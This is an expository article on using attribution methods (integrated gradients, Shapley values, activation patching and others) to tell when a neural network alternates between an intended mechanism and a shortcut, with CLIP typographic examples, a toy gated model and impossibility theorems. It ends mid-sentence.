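# Detecting when a neural network switches between an intended mechanism and a shortcut, using attribution methods

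## Shortcuts, alternating strategies and attribution methods

A neural network can often solve a task in more than one way, and the way it uses may depend on the input. It may use the mechanism its designers intended, or it may use a shortcut, which relies on a cue that correlates with the right answer in the training data and fails when that cue is missing or wrong. Attribution methods score how much each input feature, internal component or reference example contributed to an output. Researchers use them, among other things, to work out whether a network used the intended mechanism or a shortcut on a particular input.

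CLIP, an image classifier that OpenAI released in 2021, is a convenient example. It converts an image and a list of candidate labels into vectors, then picks the label whose vector is closest to the image's. It normally picks "cat" for a photograph of a cat, but it picks "goose" when the word "Goose" is printed over the cat, in an example from *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* described this effect two months after CLIP came out and noted that handwriting on paper is often enough to cause it. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reprinted one of OpenAI's pictures, an apple bearing a note that reads "iPod", which CLIP classified as an iPod.

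Liu and colleagues measured CLIP's accuracy, averaged over five model sizes, at 81.5% on ordinary photographs and between 45.6% and 57.7% on four collections of images with misleading text in them. The four collections contain different photographs from the ordinary set, so the text may not explain the whole gap. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison by printing wrong labels onto the images of a standard benchmark. They report that one of the larger CLIP models scored about 83% without the labels and about 47% with them.

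CLIP's image network is a transformer, which cuts the image into patches and uses units called attention heads to copy information from the patches into a summary vector. Hufe and colleagues also found that a small set of heads in the later half of the network (at most about a tenth of all heads) carries the printed text into that vector. When they switched those heads off, accuracy rose by 17 to 22 points on the overlaid images and changed by less than one point on the plain ones.

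These heads are more active on some images than on others. In the smallest model, the most text-selective head attends more to the patches when some of them contain text. This attention alone separated overlaid images from originals with an AUROC of 0.887 (the chance that a random overlaid image scores above a random original, where 0.5 is guessing). Some of the apparent errors were correct detections of text, because the high-scoring originals contained watermarks and copyright tags. Liu and colleagues used a similar signal, suppressing a text-carrying head only when its output was unusually large compared with its output on ordinary photographs. In one version of their method, this reduced the loss of accuracy on ordinary images from 1.0 points to 0.2 and kept most of the gain on images with text.

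### Vocabulary

The intended mechanism is the computation the designers wanted the model to use for the task, such as naming an object based on what it looks like. A shortcut is an unintended rule that gives right answers on the training data but fails when its cue is missing or misleading. The words in a web image presumably match its caption often enough to make "go by the printed word" such a rule. Which rule counts as the shortcut depends on the task. If CLIP is meant to read shop signs, using the printed word is the intended mechanism.

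A strategy is a way of getting from input to output, and two strategies differ if different changes to the input or the network's internals alter the answer. Swapping the cat for a dog changes CLIP's answer on a plain photograph, but when a word is printed over the photograph, swapping the word changes the answer instead. A gate is whatever in the input or the network determines which strategy the model uses. In CLIP, the presence of text is a gate in the input. The attention of the text-carrying heads is a good candidate for the gate inside the network, because the printed text lost its influence when Hufe and colleagues forced those heads to attend less to the image patches. A conflict input is one on which the intended mechanism and the shortcut give different answers, such as the cat marked "Goose".

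Most of this terminology comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which grouped many scattered failures under the name "shortcut learning". The paper classifies decision rules by how well they generalise. Some rules that fit the training data also work on new data from the same source, but only the intended rule still works when the data change in kind. Shortcuts are the rules that work on new data from the same source but fail when the data change in kind. In the paper's toy example, a network was trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training data, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to classify by position, so its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared at random positions.

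The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) sets out the vocabulary now in use. A spurious correlation is a correlation in the data between the label and a feature irrelevant to the intended task. A shortcut is a property of the model, and exists only if the model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, such as waterbirds' tendency to be near water. Others come from data collection, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. The distinction between data and model matters for detection, because finding a cue in an image does not establish that the model used it.

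### Four cases that look alike

Suppose that on input $x$, the intended mechanism gives some class the score $u(x)$ and the shortcut gives it the score $s(x)$. A model that always uses the shortcut, such as the star-and-moon network, outputs $f(x) = s(x)$.

Blending means using both on every input and adding their contributions, $f(x) = u(x) + s(x)$. If $u$ depends only on the object and $s$ only on the cue, then changing the cue moves the score by the same amount whatever the object is. Alternation means using one strategy on some inputs and the other on the rest:

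$$f(x) = (1-g(x))\,u(x) + g(x)\,s(x)$$

where the gate $g(x)$ is 0 or 1. Here the cue matters a great deal on some inputs and not at all on others. Real networks can sit between these two. The outputs of CLIP's heads all add up in the same summary vector, so on an image with text the object still contributes something. CLIP is better described as alternating between the object alone and a blend of object and text.

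An average over inputs cannot distinguish a network that blends two features from one that alternates between them. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) generated data from two hidden features, a core feature and a shortcut feature, and measured how much more closely a network's decisions followed the shortcut than the core, compared with the best possible classifier. They found that networks can depend on the less reliable feature if it is easier to extract, for instance because it covers more pixels. Their score is a good measure of a model's overall reliance on a shortcut. But it is the same for a network that weighs the two features equally on every input and for one that follows the shortcut on a random half of inputs and the core on the other half, because both networks agree with each feature equally often.

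The remaining case is a change of strategy during training, where the function itself changes between training steps and any single saved copy of the network may use the same strategy on every input. *Abrupt and Spontaneous Strategy Switches Emerge in Simple Regularised Neural Networks* (Löwe, Touzo and colleagues, 2024) describes small networks trained on a task that they could at first solve only by the direction of moving dots. Later, without notice, the dots' colour also began to predict the answer. Some networks switched to colour suddenly, after a long delay, and some never did. Each input feature has a "gate", but this is a learned multiplier that stays the same for every example once training ends, so it does not produce alternation. An earlier paper, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), tracks attributions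 while a network learns to play the Atari game Breakout. Relevance went first to the ball, then to the paddle, and finally to the corners of the field, where a player can dig a tunnel past the bricks. Papers use the word "switch" both for this kind of change and for alternation.

### Why test accuracy does not separate them

The usual test set comes from the same source as the training data. If the intended mechanism and the shortcut agree on every input in it, any gate between them gives the same answers. Blending them also gives the same answers, because if both sets of scores rank the right class first, so does their sum. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test set consists of conflict inputs, two models that differ only in their gate can differ in accuracy by at most $\varepsilon$. Geirhos and colleagues point out that in the star-and-moon example, classifying by shape, by position or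 by the number of white pixels would all have scored well. In *Shortcuts*, a popular version of their argument in The Gradient, some of them warn against the "same strategy assumption", which means inferring from human-like performance that a network works in a human-like way.

In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) trained small transformers on artificial documents that state an item's value several times, later state a new value once, and then ask for the current value. The intended rule, "take the latest value", and the shortcut, "take the rarest value", give the same answer on every training document. All 75 models, trained on 25 versions of the data with three random seeds each, reached at least 99.9% accuracy. To tell the rules apart, Liao and Liang edited held-out documents so that the old value appeared once and the new value many times, which leaves the right answer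 unchanged. They then recorded whether the edit moved the model's odds in the way the rarity rule predicts. For one version of the data, the odds shifted this way on 9.8% of documents with one seed, 47.7% with another and 97.7% with the third. In 13 of the 25 versions, the seeds differed by more than 30 percentage points.

The middle figure is ambiguous. If the model alternates between mechanisms, the edit would push the odds in one direction on half the documents and in the other direction on the rest. But an edit with almost no effect on the model would also give a split of about half and half, so a summary over documents can't distinguish the two cases.

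Accuracy was also an unreliable guide to changes during training. Early on, the models copied whatever value stood at a fixed distance from the end of the document. This positional shortcut could achieve only low accuracy, and accuracy did show when the models stopped relying on it. But in one run, the result of the edit test switched from indicating one mechanism to indicating the other near step 12,000, long after the model had learned to look values up (near step 4,600), and accuracy did not change.

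### Clever Hans, and two levels of detection

Machine-learning researchers often call the use of shortcuts "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in exhibitions in Germany in the early 1900s, tapping out answers with a hoof. A commission concluded in 1904 that no tricks were involved. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. The horse was responding to small involuntary movements that people made as the taps approached the right number. Lapuschkin and colleagues applied the name to an image classifier that recognised many horse pictures by a source tag in the corner. Only about a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, so the classifier must have handled the rest some other way.

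*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes four kinds of shortcut detection. The first is perturbation, which Pfungst used to find a conflict input for a horse. Perturbation methods alter the data, for example by removing bands of spatial frequency from images, and check whether performance suffers. Methods based on model performance rely on the assumption that shortcuts are easier to learn than the real task. They train a deliberately weak network, or stop training early, and look at which examples the network already gets right. Causal methods try to estimate what causes the label, for instance by comparing data from several environments. The fourth kind uses explanations of the model's outputs, mostly attributions, which a person inspects or an algorithm sorts (clustering heatmaps is the best-known version).

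Across all of these, detection can have two goals. Model-level detection establishes whether a model has learned a shortcut at all, while input-level detection identifies which inputs the model answers using the shortcut. Input-level detection is harder, but it is needed when a model alternates between the shortcut and the intended mechanism. If the model used the shortcut on every input, model-level detection would be enough.

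*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) reports both model-level and input-level evidence from one experiment on classifiers that take an image and a text as input. At the model level, planting a cue in images of handwritten digits raised the image's average share of the attribution from 39.6% to 74.9%. The researchers then flagged single inputs whose shares were unusual for the model. This caught every case in which the model followed a cue in the image and 73.8% of cases with a cue in the text, with no false alarms. Each group had at most 15 candidate inputs, so the lack of false alarms is limited evidence that the false-alarm rate is low.

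### Attribution to input features

In what follows $f(x)$ is the model's score for one class, $x_1, \dots, x_d$ are the input features (pixels or words, say), and $x'$ is a reference input, the neutral input against which some methods measure contributions. The simplest method is gradient times input:

$$a_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Gradient times input multiplies the gradient of the score with respect to a feature by the feature's value. For a linear model, this product is exactly the feature's term in the score. If a network's score has levelled off, the product can be close to zero even for a feature that mattered.

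Integrated gradients deals with the levelling off by averaging the slope along the straight line from the reference input to the actual one:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so the choice of reference input $x'$ determines which difference in output they explain. If the reference is a black image, every non-black pixel in the photograph of the cat marked "Goose" can receive credit, but if it is the same photograph without the word, only the pixels of the lettering can.

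Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's score when only the features in set $S$ are present and reference values stand in for the others. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. In words: add the features one at a time in a random order, note how much the score changes when feature $i$ arrives, and average over all orders. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so in practice people sample.

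Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and hands it back through the network, layer by layer. As Lapuschkin and colleagues give the rule, a neuron $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance already assigned to neuron $j$ in the layer above and $z_{ij}$ is what neuron $i$ contributed to neuron $j$'s activation, typically its own activation times the connecting weight. Each neuron thus splits its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they supplied, and the total stays equal to $f(x)$ all the way down to the pixels. Lapuschkin and colleagues stress that this decomposes the output itself, whereas a plain gradient describes only how the output would vary nearby.

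Grad-CAM works at the level of regions. A late layer of a convolutional network consists of feature maps $A^k$, each a coarse grid showing where some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each map by its average gradient over the $Z$ grid positions $p$, adds the maps, and keeps the positive part:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k\Big), \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_p \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_p}$$

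The result is a blurry heatmap showing where patterns that favour the class occur, so a small tag in a corner may appear as a smudge.

LIME needs no access to the network's internals. It cuts the input into pieces (patches of an image, or words), makes many variants with random pieces removed, and runs the network on each. It then fits a linear model that predicts the score from which pieces are present, giving more weight to variants close to the original. The coefficients are the attributions. They describe the network in a neighbourhood of one input, whose size depends on the weighting. If the neighbourhood includes inputs on both sides of a gate, the linear model averages over two strategies. The next section uses a model with three variables to show exactly what several of these methods do with a gate.

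### Attribution to components and to examples

Attribution to internal components asks which heads, neurons or layers produced an answer. Activation patching does this by experiment. Run the model on two inputs, $x_a$ (the cat marked "Goose") and $x_b$ (the plain cat). Then run $x_a$ again, but overwrite the output $h$ of one head with the value it had on $x_b$, and measure the change in some quantity $m$, such as the score for "goose" minus the score for "cat":

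$$\Delta_h = m\big(x_a;\ h \leftarrow h(x_b)\big) - m(x_a)$$

If the preference for "goose" drops, that head was carrying information about the text. Switching heads off, as in the CLIP experiments above, is the same operation with zero in place of $h(x_b)$.

Activation patching takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with one estimate from the gradient:

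$$\Delta_h \approx \big(h(x_b) - h(x_a)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial m(x_a)}{\partial h}$$

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch by multiplying the change in activation that the patch would make by the slope of $m$ at the starting point. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effects of all components. As with gradient times input, the slope at the starting point may be a poor guide to the effect of a large change, such as a gate switching abruptly from one state to the other.

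Attribution to reference examples explains an output by pointing to other inputs. These can be training examples. Influence functions estimate how the output would change if a given training example had counted for less. If the most influential examples for the output "goose" are pictures of words instead of birds, that is a strong hint that the model is using a text shortcut. Another version compares a new input's internal activations or attributions with those from a trusted set, a collection of inputs on which the model is assumed to have used its normal mechanism, and treats a poor match as a warning. This comparison can mislead if the assumption is wrong. Liu and colleagues calibrated their switch for CLIP on photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, which they treated as free of text. But Hufe and colleagues found watermarks and copyright tags in ImageNet photographs,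 so the trusted set may have included text.

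## What the mathematics lets an attribution show

The simplest model that alternates between two strategies has three input variables:

$$f(c,s,v) = c\,s + (1-c)\,v$$

The gate $c$ is 0 or 1 on every real input, $s$ is the strength of the shortcut's cue, and $v$ is the strength of the intended feature. The output is $s$ when $c=1$ and $v$ when $c=0$. For CLIP and the label "goose", $c$ would stand for the presence of printed text, $s$ for how well the text matches the label, and $v$ for how much the object looks like a goose. (This simplifies CLIP, where the object still affects the output when text is present.) Because the formula determines which strategy the model uses on each input, we can check attributions against a known answer.

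### Two inputs with the same output

When $c=s=v=1$, the cue and the intended feature agree, the gate is open, and the model uses only the shortcut, so changing $v$ would not change the output. If an attribution is supposed to identify what the model is using, it should be $(0,1,0)$, in the order $(c,s,v)$. Gradient times input gives this result because the partial derivatives are $s-v=0$, $c=1$ and $1-c=0$.

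Integrated gradients, with an all-zero reference input, does not. All three variables equal $t$ along the straight line from $(0,0,0)$ to $(1,1,1)$, so the scores are

$$\int_0^1 (t-t)\,dt = 0, \qquad \int_0^1 t\,dt = \tfrac12, \qquad \int_0^1 (1-t)\,dt = \tfrac12$$

Integrated gradients gives the intended feature half the credit on an input where that feature has no influence, because the gate also changes along the line from the baseline to the input. The model responds mainly to $v$ near the start, where the gate is almost closed, and mainly to $s$ near the end, where it is almost open. Integrated gradients averages the gradients over the whole line.

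The Shapley values are also $(0,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. They average each variable's effect on the output over the six orders in which the variables can be switched from 0 to 1. Switching on $v$ raises the output from 0 to 1 in the three orders where $v$ comes before $c$, and switching on $s$ does so in the three where $s$ comes after $c$. Switching on the gate $c$ raises the output in one order (after $s$, before $v$) and lowers it in another (after $v$, before $s$), so its effects cancel.

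A theorem in Sun and Sundararajan's *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) explains this agreement. The paper studies how to divide a change in a quantity, such as a firm's spending, among the variables behind it. It proves that the straight-line and random-order methods agree exactly when the function is the sum of a multilinear function (no variable appears in any term with a power above 1) and functions of single variables. The gated model meets this condition because it expands to $cs + v - cv$, which is multilinear.

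With the gate closed ($c=0$) and $s=v=1$, all three methods correctly give $(0,0,1)$. So with an all-zero reference, integrated gradients and Shapley values are correct when the model uses the intended mechanism but half wrong when it uses the shortcut, which is the case that matters more for detecting shortcuts.

Integrated gradients can misplace more than half of the credit. Replacing $c$ with $c^9$ in the formula leaves the output unchanged on every input the model can receive, since $0^9=0$ and $1^9=1$, but changes integrated gradients at $(1,1,1)$ to $(0,\tfrac1{10},\tfrac9{10})$. Most of the credit goes to $v$ because the gate now stays nearly closed for most of the line. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) gives the general rule that integrated gradients divides a product among its variables in proportion to their exponents, while Shapley values divide it equally. *Four Axiomatic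 Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) proves that this rule for products and a continuity condition uniquely determine integrated gradients. The Shapley values stay at $(0,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ because they depend only on outputs with each variable at 0 or 1. Two models that agree on every input they can receive can therefore differ fivefold in the credit that integrated gradients gives the shortcut.

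### Moving the reference input

The all-zero reference has its gate closed. Suppose the reference is $(1,0,0)$ instead, with the gate open and no evidence of either kind. The gate then stays open along the whole path to $(1,1,1)$, so integrated gradients attributes the entire output to $s$, giving $(0,1,0)$. The gate closes gradually along the path to $(0,1,1)$, and the attribution is $(0,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. The attribution is now correct for the shortcut and half wrong for the intended mechanism, the reverse of the pattern with the all-zero reference.

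Both of these references satisfy the standard advice. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), the paper that introduced integrated gradients, recommends a reference that carries no signal and on which the model's score is near zero. The model's output is 0 on both $(0,0,0)$ and $(1,0,0)$, and neither contains any evidence for the class. The paper also recommends checking that the attributions add up to the difference in output, and every set of scores above passes this check.

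*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) treats an explicit reference as an advantage because it specifies which question the attribution answers, while conceding that the reference is hard to choose. That seems the right way to read the example. Credit measured from $(0,0,0)$ explains how the output rose from a state with the gate closed, and $v$ did contribute to that rise, but this is a different question from which strategy the model is using now. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey these methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that none is free of assumptions. They want studies to report five choices, including the reference.

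Another option is to average over several references. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews such methods, among them Expected Gradients, which averages integrated gradients over references drawn from a distribution, typically the data. Averaging equally over $(0,0,0)$ and $(1,0,0)$ gives $(0,\tfrac34,\tfrac14)$ with the gate open and $(0,\tfrac14,\tfrac34)$ with it closed, so the strategy in use gets the most credit both times. More generally, if a fraction $q$ of the references has an open gate, the cue's credit is $(1+q)/2$ on the open-gate input and $q/2$ on the closed-gate one. The gap between them is $\tfrac12$ for every $q$, so in this example comparing the cue's credit across inputs is much safer than reading its credit on one input.

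### When the gate gets credit

Every method has assigned the gate a score of zero on both inputs so far. This is correct in the sense that flipping the gate when $s=v=1$ leaves the output at 1.

On the conflict input $c=1$, $s=1$, $v=0$, flipping the gate changes the output from 1 to 0, and at last the gate gets credit. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$. With the all-zero reference the gate's score is in general

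$$\mathrm{IG}_c = c\int_0^1 (ts - tv)\,dt = \frac{c\,(s-v)}{2}$$

so it is proportional to how much the two strategies disagree. On an ordinary test set, where the shortcut and the intended mechanism nearly always agree, the gate is nearly invisible.

The table collects the scores. Shapley values equal integrated gradients in every row.

| Input $(c,s,v)$ | In use | Output | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients from $(0,0,0)$ | Integrated gradients from $(1,0,0)$ |
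|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1,1)$ | shortcut | 1 | $(0,1,0)$ | $(0,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ | $(0,1,0)$ |
| $(0,1,1)$ | intended | 1 | $(0,0,1)$ | $(0,0,1)$ | $(0,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ |
| $(1,1,0)$ | shortcut | 1 | $(1,1,0)$ | $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$ | $(0,1,0)$ |
| $(1,0,1)$ | shortcut | 0 | $(-1,0,0)$ | $(-\tfrac12,0,\tfrac12)$ | $(0,0,0)$ |
| $(0,0,1)$ | intended | 1 | $(0,0,1)$ | $(0,0,1)$ | $(\tfrac12,0,\tfrac12)$ |

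The last row is also a conflict input, yet the gate scores zero from the all-zero reference. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that a feature whose value is zero always scores zero from a zero reference, because integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between the feature's value and its reference value. Opening the gate on this input would change the output from 1 to 0, so a score of zero does not show that a feature has no influence. Heatmaps have a similar limitation, since they can't highlight a cue that is absent from the explained image.

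Gradient times input identifies the strategy correctly on the first two inputs, but on the conflict input $(1,1,0)$ its scores add up to 2, while the output is 1. Sun and Sundararajan give a less artificial example. A buyer's spending is amount times price times exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12, and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5. Multiplying each change by the slope at the final values attributes a total increase of 130.5 to the three variables, but spending rose by 86.

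The other problem is saturation, which is common for gates in real networks. If the gate acts through a steep sigmoid, its gradient-times-input score is close to zero even on a conflict input where closing the gate would reverse the answer. Integrated gradients with a closed-gate baseline still assigns credit to the gate in this case.

In an image, the same pixels may carry both the gate and the cue, as the lettering does for CLIP. A heatmap then shows the sum of their scores. With the all-zero reference, the lettering would receive a score of 1 on a cat marked "Goose" but only $\tfrac12$ on a goose marked "Goose", although the toy model relies entirely on the lettering in both cases.

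### Why averages hide alternation

Suppose someone averages integrated gradients over the first two inputs, from the all-zero reference, to find out how much the model relies on the cue overall. The average of $(0,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,0,1)$ is $(0,\tfrac14,\tfrac34)$. Now consider a model that blends:

$$b(c,s,v) = \tfrac14 s + \tfrac34 v$$

The attribution for $b$ is $(0,\tfrac14,\tfrac34)$ on each of the two inputs, so its average is also $(0,\tfrac14,\tfrac34)$. The average is therefore the same for a model that uses the shortcut alone on half its inputs and one that mixes in a quarter of the shortcut on every input. The choice of method hardly matters for $b$, because the methods agree on linear models. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows more generally that any attribution meeting three common axioms equals gradient times input plus a remainder that vanishes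 when the model is linear.

The average also isn't a stable estimate of overall reliance. For the same alternating model and the same two inputs, the cue's average credit is $\tfrac14$ from the all-zero reference, $\tfrac34$ from the open-gate reference, and $\tfrac12$ with gradient times input. A blending model could produce any one of these averages. More data would not help distinguish the two kinds of model, because if the gate is open on a fraction $p$ of such inputs, the average from the all-zero reference converges to $p/2$, the same as for a blend that gives the cue a weight of $p/2$. Averaging circuits over mixed data also fails to distinguish alternating from blending.

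The spread of credit across inputs distinguishes alternation from blending. Under alternation the cue's credit is $\tfrac12$ on one input and 0 on the other, and under blending it is $\tfrac14$ on both. Real cues vary in strength, so their credit would vary somewhat under blending too, and the comparison should use inputs where the cue is equally strong. In a purely additive model, the credit that integrated gradients and Shapley values assign to a feature depends only on that feature's value and the reference. If an equally strong cue gets different credit on two inputs, measured from the same reference, the model is not simply adding the cue's contribution to those of the other features.

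That rules out blending but does not establish alternation, because other interactions have the same effect. For example, $\min(1, s+v)$ adds the two kinds of evidence up to a ceiling of 1. It has no gate, yet integrated gradients gives the cue a credit of 1 when $v=0$ and $\tfrac12$ when $v=1$.

Scores for pairs of features could separate these cases. In *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) extend integrated gradients to interactions, arguing that single-feature scores become hard to interpret when features multiply each other. The gated model is the sum of $v$, $cs$ and $-cv$, so at $(1,1,1)$ the pair $(c,s)$ contributes $+1$ and the pair $(c,v)$ contributes $-1$. These scores show that the gate turns $s$ on and $v$ off, even though the strategies agree on this input and the gate's own score is zero. In the model with a ceiling, the only interaction is between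 $s$ and $v$. The drawback is the number of pairs, which is 19,900 for a text of 200 words.

### Completeness, linearity and the impossibility theorems

A better method or a different way of reading the scores may not remove these difficulties. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that for a large family of methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, no way of reading the scores can be reliable without further assumptions about the model. SHAP is the most widely used form of Shapley-value attribution. The version they analyse replaces absent features with values drawn from a reference distribution $\mu$, usually the training data, rather than from a single reference input.

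Two properties define the family. A method is complete if its scores always add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the references:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f,\mu,x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

An attribution method is linear, in their sense, if it treats the features of an additive model separately, so that whenever $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, feature $j$ gets the score it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model. Completeness and linearity both sound harmless, and many people prefer SHAP and integrated gradients because they have such properties. Gradient times input is not complete, as the earlier scores that added up to 2 showed.

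The theorems concern a model's local behavior, meaning how its output changes when one feature $x_j$ of an input $x$ varies within a radius $\delta$ of its current value and the other features stay fixed. A user is considering two possibilities, such as "the output stays flat" and "the output rises", and wants to use the attribution scores to choose between them.

Bilodeau and colleagues assume two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around $x$, with some of the references lying outside the neighbourhood of interest. An all-black reference image usually satisfies this. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain, for each candidate behaviour, every function that follows that behaviour inside the neighbourhood and consists of two linear pieces outside it. Networks built from ReLU units compute piecewise linear functions, and moderately sized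 ones can represent any such function with a modest number of pieces.

A single feature is enough to see how the proof works. Let $x$ be the strength of a watermark, equal to 1 on the image in question and 0 on the reference, and compare the models

$$f_0(x) = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad f_1(x) = |2x-1|$$

With one feature, completeness requires the score to be $f(1)-f(0)$, which is 0 for both $f_0$ and $f_1$. But $f_0$ ignores the watermark, while the output of $f_1$ changes twice as fast as the watermark does. The opposite error is just as easy to construct with the model $\min(1,2x)$, where the watermark gets a score of 1 even though the output is flat around $x=1$.

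The general proof follows the same plan:

1. Take any local behaviour $g$ and any target score $\phi$. Let the model follow $g$ near $x_j$ and continue as a straight line outside, with a slope still to be chosen.
2. Changing the slope changes the model's average output over the references without touching its behaviour near $x_j$. By completeness, some slope makes the score exactly $\phi$.
3. Let the model ignore all other features. By linearity and completeness, feature $j$ keeps its score and the others get zero.
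4. Do this once for each candidate behaviour, with the same $\phi$. The two models now respond differently to the feature and have identical attributions throughout.

The consequence takes the form of a limit on statistical tests. Let $h(\Phi)$ be the probability that the user, on seeing the attribution $\Phi$, decides for the second behaviour. Specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the first behaviour, in the worst case over models that have it, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly deciding for the second, again in the worst case. Both constructed models have the same attribution $\Phi^*$, so specificity is at most $1-h(\Phi^*)$ and sensitivity is at most $h(\Phi^*)$. Therefore

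$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin toss that ignores the attribution altogether achieves exactly 1.

The same limit applies to detecting spurious features, where the task is to distinguish an output that does not respond at all when the feature moves by up to $\delta$ from one that responds by at least some amount $\varepsilon$. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray. This is input-level detection, since the question is about one particular image. In the earlier gated model, for instance, the intended feature scored $\tfrac12$ at $(1,1,1)$ although it had no influence.

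The theorems limit the conclusions that a user can draw from complete and linear attribution scores, such as those from SHAP and integrated gradients. Some later papers report this result inaccurately. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Sarpong and Commey describe it as a proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements.

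Caraker and colleagues prove that when two features are strongly correlated, near-optimal models exist that rank them in opposite orders, so no ranking can reflect each model faithfully, stay the same after retraining and order every pair of features all at once. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. A shortcut's cue correlates with the intended feature in the training data almost by definition. This is a good reason not to assume that an attribution for one trained network holds for another, but the theorem doesn't rule out using attribution to study one fixed network.

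### What the theorems leave open

The limit is a worst case over models, so attributions might be more reliable on trained networks than on the constructed ones. Bilodeau and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that the problem also occurs outside contrived cases. The first is a calculation for the one-variable models $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the reference distribution has mean zero and an average of $X^n$ between $\tfrac12$ and 1, then at $x=1$ the sign of any complete and linear attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time.

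The other is an experiment on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks, took 20 test inputs, and varied single features by up to 10% of their range to see whether the output responded unusually strongly. They then tested whether the size of a feature's score predicted this. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance almost everywhere. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did clearly better on some of the tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance. The image result is limited evidence about shortcuts, because the features were individual pixels, sampled ten at a time, whereas a watermark or a printed word covers many pixels that act together.

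The theorems do not apply to the plain gradient, because it is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient does indicate how the output responds to a local change in the input, if the change is small enough. How small depends on the model, and a network that switches mechanisms abruptly may have a different gradient a short distance away.

Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025), in *VARSHAP*, accept what the theorems show about Shapley values and try to fix the problem, which they attribute to references far from the input. Their first case study isolates the effect by comparing two situations. In the first, three groups of patients all follow the rule $Y = X_1 + 0.2X_2$. In the second, the third group follows $Y = X_1 - 0.05X_1X_2$ instead. For a patient at the centre of an unaffected group, SHAP gave $X_2$ a positive score in the first situation and a negative one in the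 second, although nothing had changed near that patient. VARSHAP instead perturbs the features slightly around the input and measures how much the output's variance falls when each feature is held fixed. Its scores add up to this local variance instead of to a difference in output, so it is not complete in the theorems' sense.

VARSHAP works well on the gated model. At $(1,1,1)$, with independent perturbations of standard deviation 0.1, it would assign about 98.5% of the variance to $s$. But it should fail where the gradient fails. If the gate has levelled off, small perturbations never flip it, so the attribution at a conflict input doesn't show that the gate exists.

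Another option is to make assumptions about the model. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) work out how much must be assumed. They call an explanation informative if it can narrow down the model's predictions on other inputs more than the explained prediction alone does. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but become informative if the slope and its rate of change are both bounded. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative for trees of bounded depth. These results cover tabular data, and an informative explanation can still have little practical use.

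Günther and colleagues also prove that any finite number of explanations remains uninformative for the same rich classes, which limits what the spread across inputs can show. A flexible enough function can produce each required explanation by changing its values in tiny regions that no other test input falls into. So if a cue's credit varies, the model is not additive everywhere, but in principle the interaction could occur only where no real input falls. Treating the spread as evidence that the network alternates between mechanisms assumes that the network is not that irregular. This assumption is reasonable for most trained networks, but the attributions cannot establish it. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations could rule models out with high probability instead of with certainty.

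Querying the model directly needs weaker assumptions. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of change in the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues show that evaluating the model at $n$ random values of the feature within the radius $\delta$ gives a test with perfect specificity and

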